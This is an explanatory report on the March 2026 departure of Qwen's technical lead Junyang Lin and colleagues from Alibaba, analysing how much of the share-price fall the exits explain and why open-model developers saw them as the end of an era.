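# How investors and open-source developers reacted to the Qwen leadership exits of March 2026

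## What Qwen was and who left in March 2026

Qwen is a family of AI models from Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud computing company. The models write text and code, and some work with images and speech. Anyone can download many of them for free, and by early 2026 developers around the world were building on them. On 4 March 2026, Beijing time, Qwen's technical lead, Junyang Lin, announced his resignation, and several colleagues left around the same time. Alibaba's shares fell that day, developers wrote of the end of an era, and some observers feared that the company would stop publishing its models.

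### Open and closed models

The core of a language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts them until the model produces useful output, and anyone with the trained weights and a powerful enough computer can run the model. A model has open weights if anyone can download, run and usually modify them. The press usually calls such models "open-source", which somewhat overstates their openness because the training data and code may stay private.

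A company keeps the weights of a closed model, so others can use the model only through the company's apps or its API, a paid connection that lets outside software send requests to a model on the company's servers. According to KrASIA's *Alibaba scrambles after sudden departure of Qwen tech lead* (2026), Alibaba publishes the weights of many models but not those of its flagships, the most capable models of each generation, which usually carry the name Max.

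Willison (2026), in *Something is afoot in the land of Qwen*, a post on a software developer's blog, described trying a Qwen3.5 model with 2 billion parameters. The file is 4.57 gigabytes. Quantisation, which stores each number less precisely, reduces it to 1.27 gigabytes but usually lowers quality somewhat. A developer who has downloaded the file can run it on a laptop with no internet connection, train it further on medical records that may not leave a hospital, and pass the result on to others. An API customer can only send requests and receive answers, at a price the company sets and for as long as the company keeps the model on its servers. However, API customers don't need the hardware to run the model, which matters with large models. The biggest open Qwen3.5 model is an 807-gigabyte file, far too large for an ordinary computer.

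A derivative is a model that others have made from a published one, for example by further training or by compression of the kind just described. Developers share originals and derivatives mostly on Hugging Face, the main website for open-weight models, and its download counts are the usual measure of their use. Apache 2.0, a common permissive licence, irrevocably allows developers to modify a model and use it commercially without payment. A company can withhold its next model, but it cannot take back one already released under that licence. In March 2026, developers therefore stood to lose future Qwen models but could keep using those they had already downloaded.

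### Qwen and Junyang Lin

Alibaba launched the first Qwen model, which was closed, in April 2023 under the Chinese name Tongyi Qianwen. Qwen began as a side project and broke through starting in late 2023, as its performance improved and outside developers adopted it, according to Recode China AI's *Alibaba Qwen's Lead Just Stepped Down. Is China's Open-Source Moment at Risk?* (2026). By March 2026 Alibaba had published more than 400 open Qwen models, and users had downloaded them over a billion times, Reuters reported in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper.

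Qwen appealed partly because its models came in a range of sizes. Start-ups with little money could pick a small model, while better-known companies, including Cursor, which makes a programming tool, trained Qwen models further for their own products. Many Chinese robotics firms started from the Qwen models that handle images as well as text. These examples come from the Chinese technology outlet LatePost, whose account of the resignations appears in English in Geopolitechs' *Inside the Stepping Down of Qwen’s Tech Lead* (2026). Qwen is also the name of a consumer app that Alibaba launched in November 2025 to compete with ChatGPT and ByteDance's Doubao. Lin's team, which had slightly more than 100 core members, built the underlying models. It was part of Tongyi Lab, an Alibaba research unit under Zhou Jingren, the chief technology officer of Alibaba Cloud.

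Lin earned a master's degree in linguistics at Peking University and joined Alibaba's research institute, the DAMO Academy, in 2019. In late 2022, Alibaba moved the institute's language and vision teams into its cloud division, formed Tongyi Lab and made Lin head of the Qwen project, according to Caixin Global's *In Profile* (2026). He therefore led Qwen from before its first public release. In 2025, at 32, he became the youngest employee to reach P10, one of the company's highest technical ranks. Developers abroad associated him with Qwen because he announced new models on X himself.

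Sources disagree about how much Lin was responsible for Qwen's openness. Former members of Alibaba's model team told 36Kr, another Chinese technology outlet, that the early commitment to open release was driven by Lin and Zhou Chang, a previous technical lead who later moved to ByteDance. Insiders told Caixin Global that Zhou Jingren, rather than Lin alone, set the open-source strategy. Zhou Jingren stayed at Alibaba, so if the insiders were right, the executive behind the policy remained after Lin, its best-known advocate, left.

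### The events of 2 to 4 March

Alibaba's shares trade in Hong Kong, which is on Beijing time, and in New York, which was 13 hours behind that week. Most of the times below come from LatePost and 36Kr.

| Beijing time | New York time | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March, evening | 2 March, morning | The Qwen team publishes four small Qwen3.5 models for devices such as smartphones |
| 3 March, afternoon | Night of 2 to 3 March | Lin hands in his resignation letter |
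| 4 March, 00:11 | 3 March, 11:11 | Lin announces his exit on X |
| 4 March, about 13:00 | 4 March, about midnight | Tongyi Lab holds an emergency all-hands meeting |
| 4 March, about 14:00 | 4 March, about 01:00 | Lin tells Qwen colleagues on social media to carry on as planned |

Lin's post on X read "me stepping down. bye my beloved qwen." It appeared while the New York Stock Exchange was open and the Hong Kong exchange was closed for the night. It came little more than a day after the successful release of small models whose "intelligence density" Elon Musk had praised. LatePost reported that a small group within the team heard of the resignation on 3 March, shortly after Lin handed in the letter, and that one colleague broke down in tears. Most of the staff seem to have learned of it on 4 March.

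At the all-hands meeting, which KrASIA places nearer noon, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, met the Qwen staff with Zhou Jingren and the head of personnel, Jiang Fang. Liu Dayiheng, who led the team's work on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), asked them about the team's restructuring, the direction of the models and the supply of computing power. The meeting did not settle whether Lin would leave. 36Kr reported that management was still talking to him. His message an hour later did not say whether he would go. Willison, writing the same day, took Wu's presence as a sign that Alibaba might still keep some of the people who had resigned. Recode China AI was more pessimistic, because Jiang had told the meeting that the company would not do whatever it took to keep anyone.

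Wu approved Lin's resignation on 5 March, according to CnTechPost's *Alibaba CEO reaffirms open-source AI strategy after exec departures* (2026). The company confirmed the departure in a letter to staff, which Reuters described in The Standard's *Alibaba forms task force to boost AI development after Qwen chiefs exit*. The letter also set up a task force under Wu and two technology chiefs to speed up work on Alibaba's models. Wu promised to keep to the open-source strategy. Lin's last day at Alibaba was 7 March.

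### Who else left

Yu Bowen headed post-training, the later stage of training that teaches a model to follow instructions rather than merely continue a text. He had led the development of the Qwen-Instruct models. Reuters, citing LatePost, reported that he resigned on 4 March, the day of Lin's announcement. *Qwen AI Head Quits, Taking Alibaba's Top AI Staff Departures to Three* (Zhang, 2026), a report for the business news service Yicai, dated his resignation to 2 March.

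It is less clear when Binyuan Hui, who led Qwen's coding models, left. Reuters dated his exit to January 2026, and LatePost reported that he joined Meta that month. But *Qwen Core Team Resigns* (Zhang and Xing, 2026) records that Hui wrote "bye qwen, me too" after Lin's post, so 36Kr listed him among the people who resigned with Lin. The simplest way to reconcile the reports is that Hui changed jobs in January and said goodbye publicly only in March. If so, his departure could not have been a response to Lin's. Reuters likewise called Lin the third senior Qwen executive to leave in 2026, after Hui and Yu.

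Kaixin Li, a core contributor to Qwen3.5 and to the team's vision and coding models, also published a farewell after Lin's. Several younger researchers resigned the same day, according to 36Kr, which gave neither names nor a number. The confirmed departures in the first days of March are therefore Lin, Yu and Li; Hui had already left. They were a small share of a core team of about 100 people, but they included the overall lead and the head of post-training.

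### The reported reasons

Lin's post did not explain why he was leaving, and neither he nor Alibaba answered Reuters's questions. 36Kr confirmed that he submitted the resignation himself and did not support rumours that the company had forced him out. LatePost reported that the resignation surprised Alibaba. The best-supported reason is a reorganisation. According to LatePost's unnamed sources, the Qwen team had until then handled every stage of training its models, and Tongyi Lab planned to divide it into separate groups for pre-training (the first stage, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text), post-training, text and multimodal work. *Alibaba’s AI Model Chief Resigns* (Caixin Global, 2026) also cites a company source who described a restructuring. The plan would have left Lin managing fewer people, and it conflicted with his argument over the past year that the stages of training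 should move closer together. At the all-hands meeting, Jiang Fang in effect confirmed that a change was under way. "We didn't communicate this organizational change well enough," she said, according to 36Kr. She and her colleagues called the change an expansion and denied that internal politics had played a part. None of them is on record as saying that it made Lin leave, and LatePost called the connection only likely.

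Other explanations concern rivalry inside the laboratory. Alibaba had hired Zhou Hao, a senior Google DeepMind researcher who had worked on Gemini, and he reported directly to Zhou Jingren, as Lin did. Zhou Hao was rumoured to be replacing Lin, but 36Kr found that his role was still under discussion and that many employees expected him to lead post-training, Yu's old area. An insider told Lu (2026), in *Qwen AI Head's Departure Is Linked to Intense Internal Race, Insider Says*, that Alibaba assigns several teams to the same important project. Lin had already been competing with Steven Hoi, another scientist under Zhou Jingren, and Zhou Hao could have become the next competitor. Qwen's growth had added to the friction. Lin had set up a robotics group within Qwen in October 2025, as Bloomberg's *Alibaba’s Qwen Technology Lead Sets Up In-House Robot AI Team* (2025) reported, although another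 Tongyi team was working on similar models. Qwen's image and speech models also overlapped with those of two sister teams, Wan and Bailing. Qwen had proposed a merger with Wan and developed its own image model after the proposal failed. LatePost's sources also said that some executives thought Qwen3.5 was half-finished and that people within Alibaba questioned whether free models were hurting API sales.

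Lin described the shortage of computing power at a panel in January 2026. He said that American companies put a large part of their capacity into research on the next generation of models, whereas for Chinese companies "just fulfilling delivery requirements already consumes the vast majority of our compute", in the translation in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*. At the all-hands meeting, Qwen staff complained more sharply that outside start-ups could easily buy capacity from Alibaba Cloud while the company's own model builders went short. Zhou Jingren conceded that resources were tight and attributed the difference to historical causes. Qwen also had far fewer staff than ByteDance's Seed team, which does comparable work and reportedly had close to 2,000 people. Team members told 36Kr that the lack of computing power had slowed their work for a long time, and Lin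 had stayed through it. The reorganisation was new in March, so it is the likelier trigger, with the lack of computing power as a background grievance.

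## How much of the fall in Alibaba's shares was due to the exits

Alibaba's shares fell between 4% and 5% in Hong Kong on 4 March 2026, the first trading day there after Lin's post. The whole Hong Kong market was falling that day because of the war in Iran, and Alibaba fell only 1 to 2 percentage points more than the market. Its shares often differ from the market by that much on days without such news, and the gap was small compared with the fall after Alibaba's quarterly results two weeks later. Some commentators nevertheless concluded that investors had sold the shares because Alibaba had lost the head of its AI models.

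### Two explanations

Investors had good reason to care who ran Qwen, because Alibaba's spending on AI would earn less if Qwen's models fell behind. Alibaba had pledged more than $53 billion for AI and infrastructure, according to a syndicated report, NDTV's *Alibaba Group's AI Head, Who Warned Of US-China Tech Gap, Steps Down*. KrASIA cited an unnamed investor who expected six months to a year of delay. *Alibaba Qwen AI Leaders Exit As Execution Risks Draw Investor Focus*, on the investors' website Simply Wall St, treated the resignations as a risk to the company's ability to carry out its plans. gmt8press' *The Leadership Crisis* conceded that the war had hurt the shares but argued that the exits had clearly made the fall worse, since Alibaba had fallen further than the market.

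The war selloff began two days before the resignations became public. Hong Kong shares fell on Monday 2 March after Israel and the United States launched strikes on Iran. The main index, the Hang Seng, lost as much as 2.8% in early trading. The Hang Seng Tech Index fell below 5,000 to its lowest level since April 2025, according to Caixin Global's *Hong Kong Stocks Slide as Mideast Strikes Spur Risk Aversion* (2026). On 3 March the Hang Seng lost another 1.1% and closed at 25,768, a two-month low, according to Trading Economics' *Hang Seng Falls to Two-Month Low on Iran War Fallout*. By late morning on 4 March it was down a further 2.6%. Husna (2026), in *Hong Kong Stocks Tumble to Near 11-Week Low*, attributed this to fears that a wider war would cut energy supplies, raise inflation and delay interest rate cuts. Weak figures for Chinese manufacturing and services also contributed.

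Simply Wall St calculated that Alibaba's American shares had lost 20% in 30 days, based on a price of about $135.59, their close on 3 March. Lin's post announcing the resignation appeared less than five hours before that close, so nearly all of the fall came before anyone outside the company knew Lin was leaving. Technology shares also fell more widely, with an index of 100 of them losing 8% in February, according to *香港交易所科技 100 指数* (2026), a factsheet from the Hong Kong exchange (HKEX).

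### The four reported figures

News outlets reported falls of between 4% and 5.3% for the same day, and these figures are compatible because the price moved throughout the session. Reuters, in The Standard, reported a 4% fall at an unspecified time in the afternoon, when the Hong Kong market was down 2.8%. NDTV reported a fall of as much as 4.5% by the time of writing. The Azerbaijani news agency ABC.AZ (2026) reported a 5.1% fall, to HK$127.90, and a fall of almost 3% in the Hang Seng. It posted this at 11:44, which is 15:44 in Hong Kong if the time is Baku's. Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, reported a fall of up to 5.3%, apparently the low of the day.

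None of the four figures is clearly a closing one. Hong Kong's main session ends at 16:00, so the 5.1% is probably the nearest to the close. If a 5.1% fall took the shares to HK$127.90, they had closed at about HK$134.8 on 3 March.

Wallstreetcn's market note *The Hang Seng Index opened down 1.16%* (2026) gives an earlier reading, from 09:26, just before normal trading began. Together, the reports show that Alibaba fell further behind the market as the day went on.

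| Hong Kong time, 4 March | Alibaba | Hang Seng Index | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:26 | down over 2% | down 1.16% | about 1 |
| Afternoon | down 4% | down 2.8% | 1.2 |
| About 15:44 | down 5.1% | down almost 3% | about 2.1 |

The news had been out for more than nine hours when the Hong Kong market opened, so investors had had time to consider it. Alibaba, its AI rival Baidu and the chipmaker SMIC all opened down by similar amounts, each over 2%, though only Alibaba had just lost the head of its AI models. The carmaker XPeng was down nearly 3%. This comparison favours the war as the main cause of Alibaba's fall.

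The widening gap between Alibaba's shares and the index later in the day is better evidence that the exits affected the price. Investors learned more as the session went on, including that Yu Bowen had also left and that management had called an emergency meeting. But shares also drift away from the index over a day for no identifiable reason, and three readings are too few to tell whether the exits widened the gap.

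### The abnormal return

Economists who want to know how a piece of news affected a share first estimate how the share would have moved without it. The abnormal return is the part of the actual move that remains after they subtract the part due to the general market:

abnormal return = share's return − (beta × market's return)

Beta is a measure of how strongly a share usually moves with the market. A share with a beta of 1 tends to fall 1% when the market falls 1%, and a share with a beta of 2 tends to fall 2%. (The full formula also subtracts the share's average drift, which is negligible over a single day.)

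Reuters reported that Alibaba's shares fell 4% while the market fell 2.8%. Assuming a beta of 1, the market's fall alone would have taken Alibaba down 2.8%, so the abnormal return was −4 − (−2.8) = −1.2 percentage points. On this assumption, the market explains 70% of the fall, and the exits can explain at most the other 30%, unless good news about Alibaba offset part of their effect.

The result depends heavily on beta, which is how much Alibaba usually moves relative to the Hang Seng. A beta of about 1.43 (Alibaba's 4% fall divided by the index's 2.8%) would explain the whole fall, leaving nothing to attribute to the exits. With the later figures from ABC.AZ, taking "almost 3%" as 3%, the required beta is 1.7.

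| Assumed beta | Abnormal return in the afternoon (shares −4%, market −2.8%) | Abnormal return at about 15:44 (shares −5.1%, market −3%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.79 | −1.8 | −2.7 |
| 1 | −1.2 | −2.1 |
| 1.43 | 0 | −0.8 |
| 1.7 | +0.8 | 0 |

The lowest beta in the table, 0.79, is Google's figure for Alibaba's American shares. Google does not state the benchmark, and if it is an American index, the figure is a poor guide to how the shares move with the Hang Seng. A beta of 1.43 is possible, because on some days Alibaba moves much more than the Hong Kong market. On 1 April, for example, the Hang Seng rose 2.0% and Alibaba 3.1%, according to AASTOCKS's *HSI Up 505 pts; HSTI Up 106 pts*, a market summary from a Hong Kong financial data service.

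However, a high beta against the Hang Seng probably doesn't explain the fall on 4 March. It would make sense if technology shares exaggerated the index's movements, but that morning they fell by less than the index. Husna recorded a fall of 1.5% for technology shares and 2.6% for the index as a whole. Financial companies led the decline, and the insurer AIA lost 4.6%, more than Alibaba had lost when Reuters wrote. Alibaba may therefore have done worse against other technology companies than the 1.2-point gap suggests. Something besides the war fairly likely pushed the shares down, but it could have been ordinary buying and selling.

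### Comparison with normal daily noise

A share rarely moves exactly with the market, even without important news. An abnormal return is evidence of an effect only if it is large compared with these ordinary differences.

Investing.com's *Alibaba Group Holdings Ltd ADR (BABA)* (2026) lists the closing prices of the American shares for the 22 trading days from 30 March to 29 April. Calculated from these prices, the standard deviation of the daily changes, or how far they typically were from their average, is 2.3 percentage points. The shares moved by more than 1.2% on 15 of the 22 days but by 4% or more on only one. A difference of 1.2 points was therefore ordinary for Alibaba, although the total fall on 4 March was unusual.

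That comparison slightly understates the case for the exits as the cause, because the 2.3 points include movements of the whole market, which the abnormal return leaves out. HKEX put the volatility of its 100 technology shares at 26.73% a year, measured over six months, which is about 1.7 points a day. If Alibaba moves one for one with those shares, the daily volatility specific to Alibaba is the square root of 2.3² − 1.7², or about 1.5 points. This is only a rough estimate, because the 2.3 and 1.7 figures cover different months and different markets.

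Researchers usually want an abnormal return of about two standard deviations, here about 3 points, before they rule out chance. The gap in the Reuters figures is 0.8 standard deviations, and the larger gap late in the session is 1.4. Even the abnormal return of −2.7 points, calculated from the later prices and the lowest beta, is below the threshold. The exits may still have moved the price, but the share price isn't enough to show it, because a real effect of 1 or 2 points would be hard to detect on any single day.

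Alibaba's shares had lagged further behind the market less than two weeks earlier. On 20 February they fell 4.9% while the Hang Seng fell 1.1%, a gap of 3.8 points, according to a market commentary on the Interactive Brokers website (2026). Two other Chinese internet companies also fell that day, Tencent by 2.1% and Baidu by 6.3%. There was no resignation to explain Alibaba's fall, and the news about Qwen was if anything good, since the model had helped with 130 million shopping orders over the Lunar New Year holiday. In late February the shares lost another 3.6% in one day when the broker Haitong International cut its forecast of Alibaba's quarterly profit, AASTOCKS reported.

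Finviz's *Elon Musk Praised Alibaba's LLM. Then Its Leader Quit* puts Alibaba's market value at $323.71 billion, which matches the New York close on 3 March. At that value, a gap of 1.2 points is worth about $3.9 billion, and one of 2.1 points about $6.8 billion. It would be wrong to treat either sum as the value investors put on Lin and Lin's colleagues, because by the estimate above, Alibaba's value typically differs by almost $5 billion a day from what the market's movement would predict, usually without anyone looking for a cause.

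### The first reaction in New York

Lin's post left American investors almost five hours of trading on 3 March, so they could react before anyone in Hong Kong could trade.

Each American share of Alibaba represents eight ordinary shares, according to GuruFocus' *Alibaba Qwen AI Head Lin Junyang Steps Down*, and a US dollar buys about 7.8 Hong Kong dollars. The Hong Kong close of HK$134.8 on 3 March, about eight hours before the post, was therefore equivalent to about $138 per American share. The American shares closed in New York that day at $135.59, roughly 2% lower.

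This 2% is the combined effect of the post and everything else that happened between the two closes. American share futures, which are bets on where the market will open, had already tumbled during the Hong Kong day, so part of the fall may have come before the post. The Hang Seng opened 1.16% lower on 4 March, which suggests roughly how much that night's general news moved Hong Kong shares. If Alibaba would have fallen by as much without the resignation, about 0.8 percentage points of the 2% remain unexplained. Alibaba's opening fall of just over 2% in Hong Kong then mostly brought the local price into line with New York's.

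| Time in New York | American share price | Source of the price |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February, close | $144.06 | official close |
| 2 March, 12:41 | $142.33 | during trading |
| 3 March, 03:00 | about $138 | converted from the Hong Kong close |
| 3 March, close | $135.59 | official close |
| 4 March, before the opening | $135.40 | early trading |
| 4 March, close | about $132 to $134 | inferred from the next morning's quote |
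| 5 March, before the opening | $129.70 | early trading |

The first two prices come from Google Finance's *Alibaba Group Holding Ltd*. The American share price at the end of February was about $6 higher than the equivalent Hong Kong price shortly before Lin's post, so more than two-thirds of the decline from 27 February to 3 March happened before the post.

Alibaba's American shares barely fell before the New York market opened on 4 March, although its Hong Kong shares had dropped. *Alibaba Shock* (Lahiri, 2026) reported a pre-opening price of $135.40, only 0.14% below the previous close. The Hong Kong session was over by then, and the price there of HK$127.90 was equivalent to about $131 in New York. A single pre-opening quote is weak evidence because few people trade at that time, but this one suggests that American investors did not see the news as disastrous. The shares fell in New York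 later that day, probably by 1.4% to 2.4%.

gmt8press' *US Stock Market Move* reported that Alibaba's shares fell again on 5 March, by more than 2% in early trading, and connected the drop with Lin's resignation. But the resignation post was almost two days old by then, and the war continued. Investors may still have been reacting to the resignation, since Alibaba had only just confirmed it, but the report offered no evidence that they were selling for that reason.

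### The price through March

Alibaba's letter confirming Lin's exit became public during Hong Kong trading on 5 March. Pan and Chen (2026) reported it for Reuters in *Alibaba forms task force to boost AI development after Qwen chief's exit*. The shares did not recover quickly in New York, where the price of $129.70 came some hours after the letter. On the afternoon of 6 March, Alibaba also denied rumours of mass resignations and called the team stable (Yicai Global, 2026).

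Within two weeks of the exits, Alibaba's shares had recovered most of their fall. They closed in Hong Kong at HK$132.0 on 19 March, 2.1% below their close before Lin's post. The Hang Seng fell 1.0% over the same period, so the gap between Alibaba's fall and the index's had shrunk from about 2.1 percentage points late on 4 March to about 1 point.

The evidence is too weak to credit Alibaba's statements for this. Random differences between a share's movements and the market's accumulate over time, so with 1.5 points of noise a day, a gap of about 5 points after 12 trading days would be unremarkable. The figures are consistent with a lasting effect of a point or two, or with none, but they make it unlikely that the exits started a large and lasting fall.

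| Hong Kong close | Alibaba | Change since 3 March | Hang Seng Index | Change since 3 March | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | HK$134.8 | | 25,768 | | |
| 19 March | HK$132.0 | −2.1% | 25,500 | −1.0% | 1.0 |
| 20 March | HK$123.7 | −8.2% | about 25,270 | −1.9% | 6.3 |
| 25 March | HK$128.9 | −4.4% | 25,335 | −1.7% | 2.7 |
| 1 April | HK$122.7 | −9.0% | 25,294 | −1.8% | 7.1 |

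The large fall came on 20 March, the first Hong Kong session after Alibaba published its quarterly results. The shares fell 6.3%, while the Hang Seng lost 0.9% and the Hang Seng Tech Index 2.5%. Adjusted profit had dropped by 67%, far more than investors had expected, according to AASTOCKS. Revenue had grown only 2%, also less than expected, according to Bloomberg's *Jack Ma-Backed Ant’s Profit Fell 91% on AI Spending, Fair Value* (2026). Assuming a beta of 1 against the Hang Seng, the abnormal return on 20 March was −5.4 points, worth about $17 billion. That is four and a half times the gap in the Reuters figures for 4 March, and well outside normal daily variation.

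Alibaba's results came out after the Hong Kong close on 19 March, so its American shares moved a day before its Hong Kong shares. The American shares fell to $122.67 that day, their lowest price since August 2025, according to Trading Economics' *Alibaba Stock Price Hits 24-week Low* (2026).

The exits could not have caused the poor results, because the results covered the last three months of 2025. *China ETF News*, a commentary from KraneShares, which sells funds of Chinese shares, attributed the lower profit to Alibaba's heavy spending on AI and on instant commerce, the delivery of food and other goods to city customers within half an hour. A week later, KraneShares singled out the subsidies that Alibaba and its competitors paid to attract customers. AASTOCKS's *HSI Up 272 pts; HSTI Up 92 pts* reported that on 25 March Alibaba rose 4.6% and Meituan, its main rival in food delivery, rose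 13.9%. Since both rose on the same day, this suggests that the delivery business was affecting Alibaba's shares more than anything about its models.

Tencent's shares also fell that month, although none of its AI leaders had left. They dropped almost 7% on 19 March, their worst day since the previous April, after the company said it would invest more in AI in 2026 following curbs on chips, according to RTHK's *HK stocks joins regional retreat at Israel escalation* (2026). The market was also weak that day because the attacks on Iran had escalated. By 17 March, the Hang Seng Tech Index had already dropped about 24% from its October high. Caixin Global (2026) listed heavy spending by the large technology companies among the reasons for that decline, along with the war, inflation and a shift in what investors wanted from AI companies.

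The American shares closed at $138.59 on 16 April, about where they had stood just before Lin's post. In August, a share placement (a sale of stock to selected investors) led to a much sharper fall of 8.4%, which Dina (2026), in *Alibaba share placement*, called the steepest in over a year. The fall on 11 June is a closer parallel to March. Alibaba replaced the head of DingTalk, its workplace messaging app, and the shares fell more than 5%, according to 证券时报 (Securities Times), a Chinese financial newspaper. That headline also put a management change next to a fall in the share price, and without the market's movement that day for comparison, it is no better evidence of a connection.

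### Analysts' views

In mid-March, after the exits, 37 analysts recommended buying Alibaba shares and one recommended selling, according to Investing.com. Their average target price, which analysts usually set for the next 12 months, was 48% above the market price. Analysts seldom advise clients to sell shares in a large company, so the count is a poor measure of how worried they were, but the resignations did not cause a wave of downgrades.

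The American broker Susquehanna lowered its target from $190 to $170 on 26 March, a week after Alibaba reported its results and three weeks after Lin left, according to a Reuters headline carried by the trading platform iTiger. Even the reduced target was well above the market price. In September, Google listed all 12 analysts who had rated the shares in the previous three months as recommending a purchase. They included Joyce Ju of Bank of America Securities and Robin Zhu of Bernstein, who kept a buy recommendation that month with a target of $165. The shares then stood at about $110, so the analysts had remained optimistic through a fall much larger than the one in early March.

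## Why developers called it the end of an era

While stock analysts kept recommending Alibaba's shares, many developers wrote as if Qwen itself were ending. Their best argument was that Lin was the person at Qwen whom outside programmers and companies knew, and Alibaba could not simply appoint someone to take over those relationships. The size of this loss is hard to judge because many of the warmest tributes came from Lin's colleagues and from companies that host Qwen models. At least one part of the work, preparing outside companies for a new model's launch, continued after Lin left.

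### The posts

By 4 a.m. in Beijing, less than four hours after Lin's announcement on X, the post had more than 5,000 likes and over 700 comments. Most of the comments thanked the Qwen team and other developers of open models, according to LatePost's report in Geopolitechs. Most of the people responding were probably outside China, because it was mid-afternoon in New York and evening in Europe, and mainland China blocks X.

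KrASIA quoted the best-known tribute, from Yuchen Jin of the American company Hyperbolic Labs. Feng's *Shockwaves at Alibaba Qwen* collected several posts by team members and added an argument about why Lin mattered.

| Person | Position in March 2026 | Reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Yuchen Jin | Founder and chief technology officer of Hyperbolic Labs, which hosts open models for customers | "End of an era" |
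| Wenting Zhao | Member of the Qwen team | Also wrote of the end of an era |
| Chujie Zheng | Member of the Qwen team | "Qwen is nothing without its people" |
| Chen Cheng | Contributor to Qwen | Wrote that leaving was not really Lin's choice |
| Tiezhen Wang | Employee of Hugging Face | Reportedly called the departure an immense loss |
| Simon Willison | Software developer and blogger | Hoped that Qwen3.5 would not be Qwen's "swan song" |
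| Ruohang Feng | Founder of Pigsty, an open-source database project | Wrote that a project like Qwen needs "a living bridge to global developers" |

Chen added that the team had still been releasing models with Lin the night before. Feng thought the timing looked more like an internal power struggle than a planned career move. 36Kr had confirmed that Lin submitted the resignation himself, but the two accounts are compatible, since people sometimes resign when a reorganisation takes away the job they wanted. Chen's remark is good evidence of how at least one colleague saw the exit, but weaker evidence of what management intended.

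Zheng borrowed the sentence from OpenAI's employees, who had posted the same words about their own company in November 2023, after its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman returned within a week. Members of the Qwen team may have hoped for a similar result, and one commenter on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, thought the resignations were an attempt to make management change its mind. If so, the slogan was partly an unsuccessful attempt to pressure management.

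Willison was concerned mainly about the researchers' skill, while Jin and Feng were more concerned with Qwen as a project that outsiders could rely on. Willison admired the team's ability to get good results from smaller and smaller models and wrote that it would be "a real tragedy" if the team broke up now. The researchers could take their skill to another laboratory, though, and he looked forward to seeing what they would do next.

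Some developers had seen other open models fade. A Hacker News user who thanked Lin and the team listed WizardLM, Yi and Meta's Llama as families that people running models on their own computers had already lost, and added Qwen. This history helps explain why a single resignation could look like the end of the project.

### What a technical lead does for outside developers

To run a new model, developers need both its weights and a program that uses them to carry out the model's calculations, such as vLLM, which is open-source and widely used. If a new model has the same internal design as an older one, vLLM can usually run it immediately. If the design is new, someone must first write code for it, which is much easier when the model's makers share the details before the launch. Without those details, developers may have to wait, or they may run the model with faulty code and conclude that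 the model is bad.

Qwen3-Next, which Alibaba released in September 2025, had a new design. Language models use a mechanism called attention to relate each word to the words before it. The usual kind compares every word with all the earlier ones, so the computation it needs rises steeply as a text gets longer. In about three-quarters of its layers, Qwen3-Next used a kind that needs less computation, and it kept the more thorough kind in the rest, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSeek, who?*. Existing software needed new code to handle the combination.

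The model has 80 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion of them for each token, which is a word or part of a word. This reduces computation, but the computer must still hold all 80 billion in memory. In the format Hyperbolic used, each parameter takes two bytes, so the whole model takes about 160 gigabytes. Few developers have a machine with that much memory, so many could try the model at full precision only through a hosting company.

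vLLM (2025) announced support for Qwen3-Next on 11 September. Users had to install the nightly build, a test version that changes every day, which suggests that the work was finished only just in time. Hyperbolic announced on the same day that it was hosting the model. It called itself the first company to serve Qwen3-Next on Hugging Face and described a partnership with the Qwen team, according to Blockchain.News, which relayed the company's posts on X. Hyperbolic also said that on long texts the model was about ten times as fast as the older Qwen3-32B. For a hosting company, that means serving many more customers with the same hardware, provided that the software makes proper use of the new design.

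As part of this launch, Lin explained on X that the team had been experimenting with such mixed designs for about a year, VentureBeat reported. Engineers deciding whether to write code for Qwen3-Next could conclude from this that the design was probably more than a one-off experiment, and Qwen3.5 later used it. Jin therefore knew from experience how useful a cooperative model team could be. Jin also had a business reason to value one, because being first to offer a popular model brings a hosting company customers.

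Other problems appear only after a launch, when many people try a model on different machines. In the Hacker News discussion of Willison's post, one user reported that Qwen3.5 failed to operate other programs with its default template, a file that formats a conversation for the model. Another said that some early compressed versions got stuck in loops. A technical lead who follows such reports can have a file corrected or ask for changes in the next round of training. KrASIA wrote that such feedback sped up Qwen's early development. But developers can solve some of these problems without the lead. The user with the faulty template had already found a better one on the model's Hugging Face discussion page.

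A technical lead also influences which model sizes a team publishes. Willison had heard good reports of the Qwen3.5 models with 27 billion and 35 billion parameters, which can write code and fit on a Mac with 32 or 64 gigabytes of memory. One Hacker News user ran the larger model on a gaming graphics card at about 30 tokens a second, faster than most people read. Alibaba earns nothing directly when people run a model on their own computers, so someone inside the company has to argue for these sizes. Willison credited Lin with a key role in the open releases from 2024 on, although insiders disagree about how much of the policy was Lin's.

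All this affects whether companies will build products on Qwen, because they have to judge whether later versions will come and suit their needs. That is easier when a named person explains the team's plans and answers questions. Feng expected Qwen's models, API and app to continue without Lin, but thought that losing Qwen's public face might be the most serious loss.

### Whether Alibaba could appoint a replacement

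A successor would not inherit Lin's contacts or reputation, even though Alibaba could hand over his title, staff and budget in a day. Lin had led the project since before its first public release, so outside developers knew from years of experience how far to trust what he told them. A successor would have to earn the same trust over several launches.

A successor would also need enough power inside the company to change a release, not just answer developers' questions. Lin could take complaints straight to the people who could fix them because they all worked in the same team. After the planned split, even a well-liked successor might have to negotiate with other managers before promising anything to outsiders. Feng similarly argued that no amount of spending automatically removes friction within an organisation.

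The exits may have ended a plan that would have brought the team closer to developers abroad. Kaixin Li wrote in a farewell post that Qwen had intended to set up a technical base in Singapore, but that this was no longer viable without Lin. Feng, who reported the post, warned that much of the public discussion was hard to verify.

There are also good reasons to doubt that the exits ended an era. According to LatePost's account in Geopolitechs, Lin often told the leaders of smaller teams that their most important task was to recruit people better than themselves, and that anything less was a failure. If Lin followed this advice, the team should have included people who could take over. Qwen had also changed technical leads before, when Lin succeeded Zhou Chang, and its models became far better known afterwards. However, that handover was probably easier because Zhou Chang had been less prominent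 as the public face of Qwen.

Alibaba took about six months to settle the succession. In September 2026 it made Liu Dayiheng, who had questioned management at the emergency meeting in March, head of the Qwen language models. The Information's *Alibaba Appoints New Head of Qwen LLM Team* cited two employees who said the appointment made the leadership clearer after several reorganisations. Liu already knew the team and its models, which an outside recruit would not have. The delay supports the view that Lin was hard to replace, but the reorganisations may have caused part of it.

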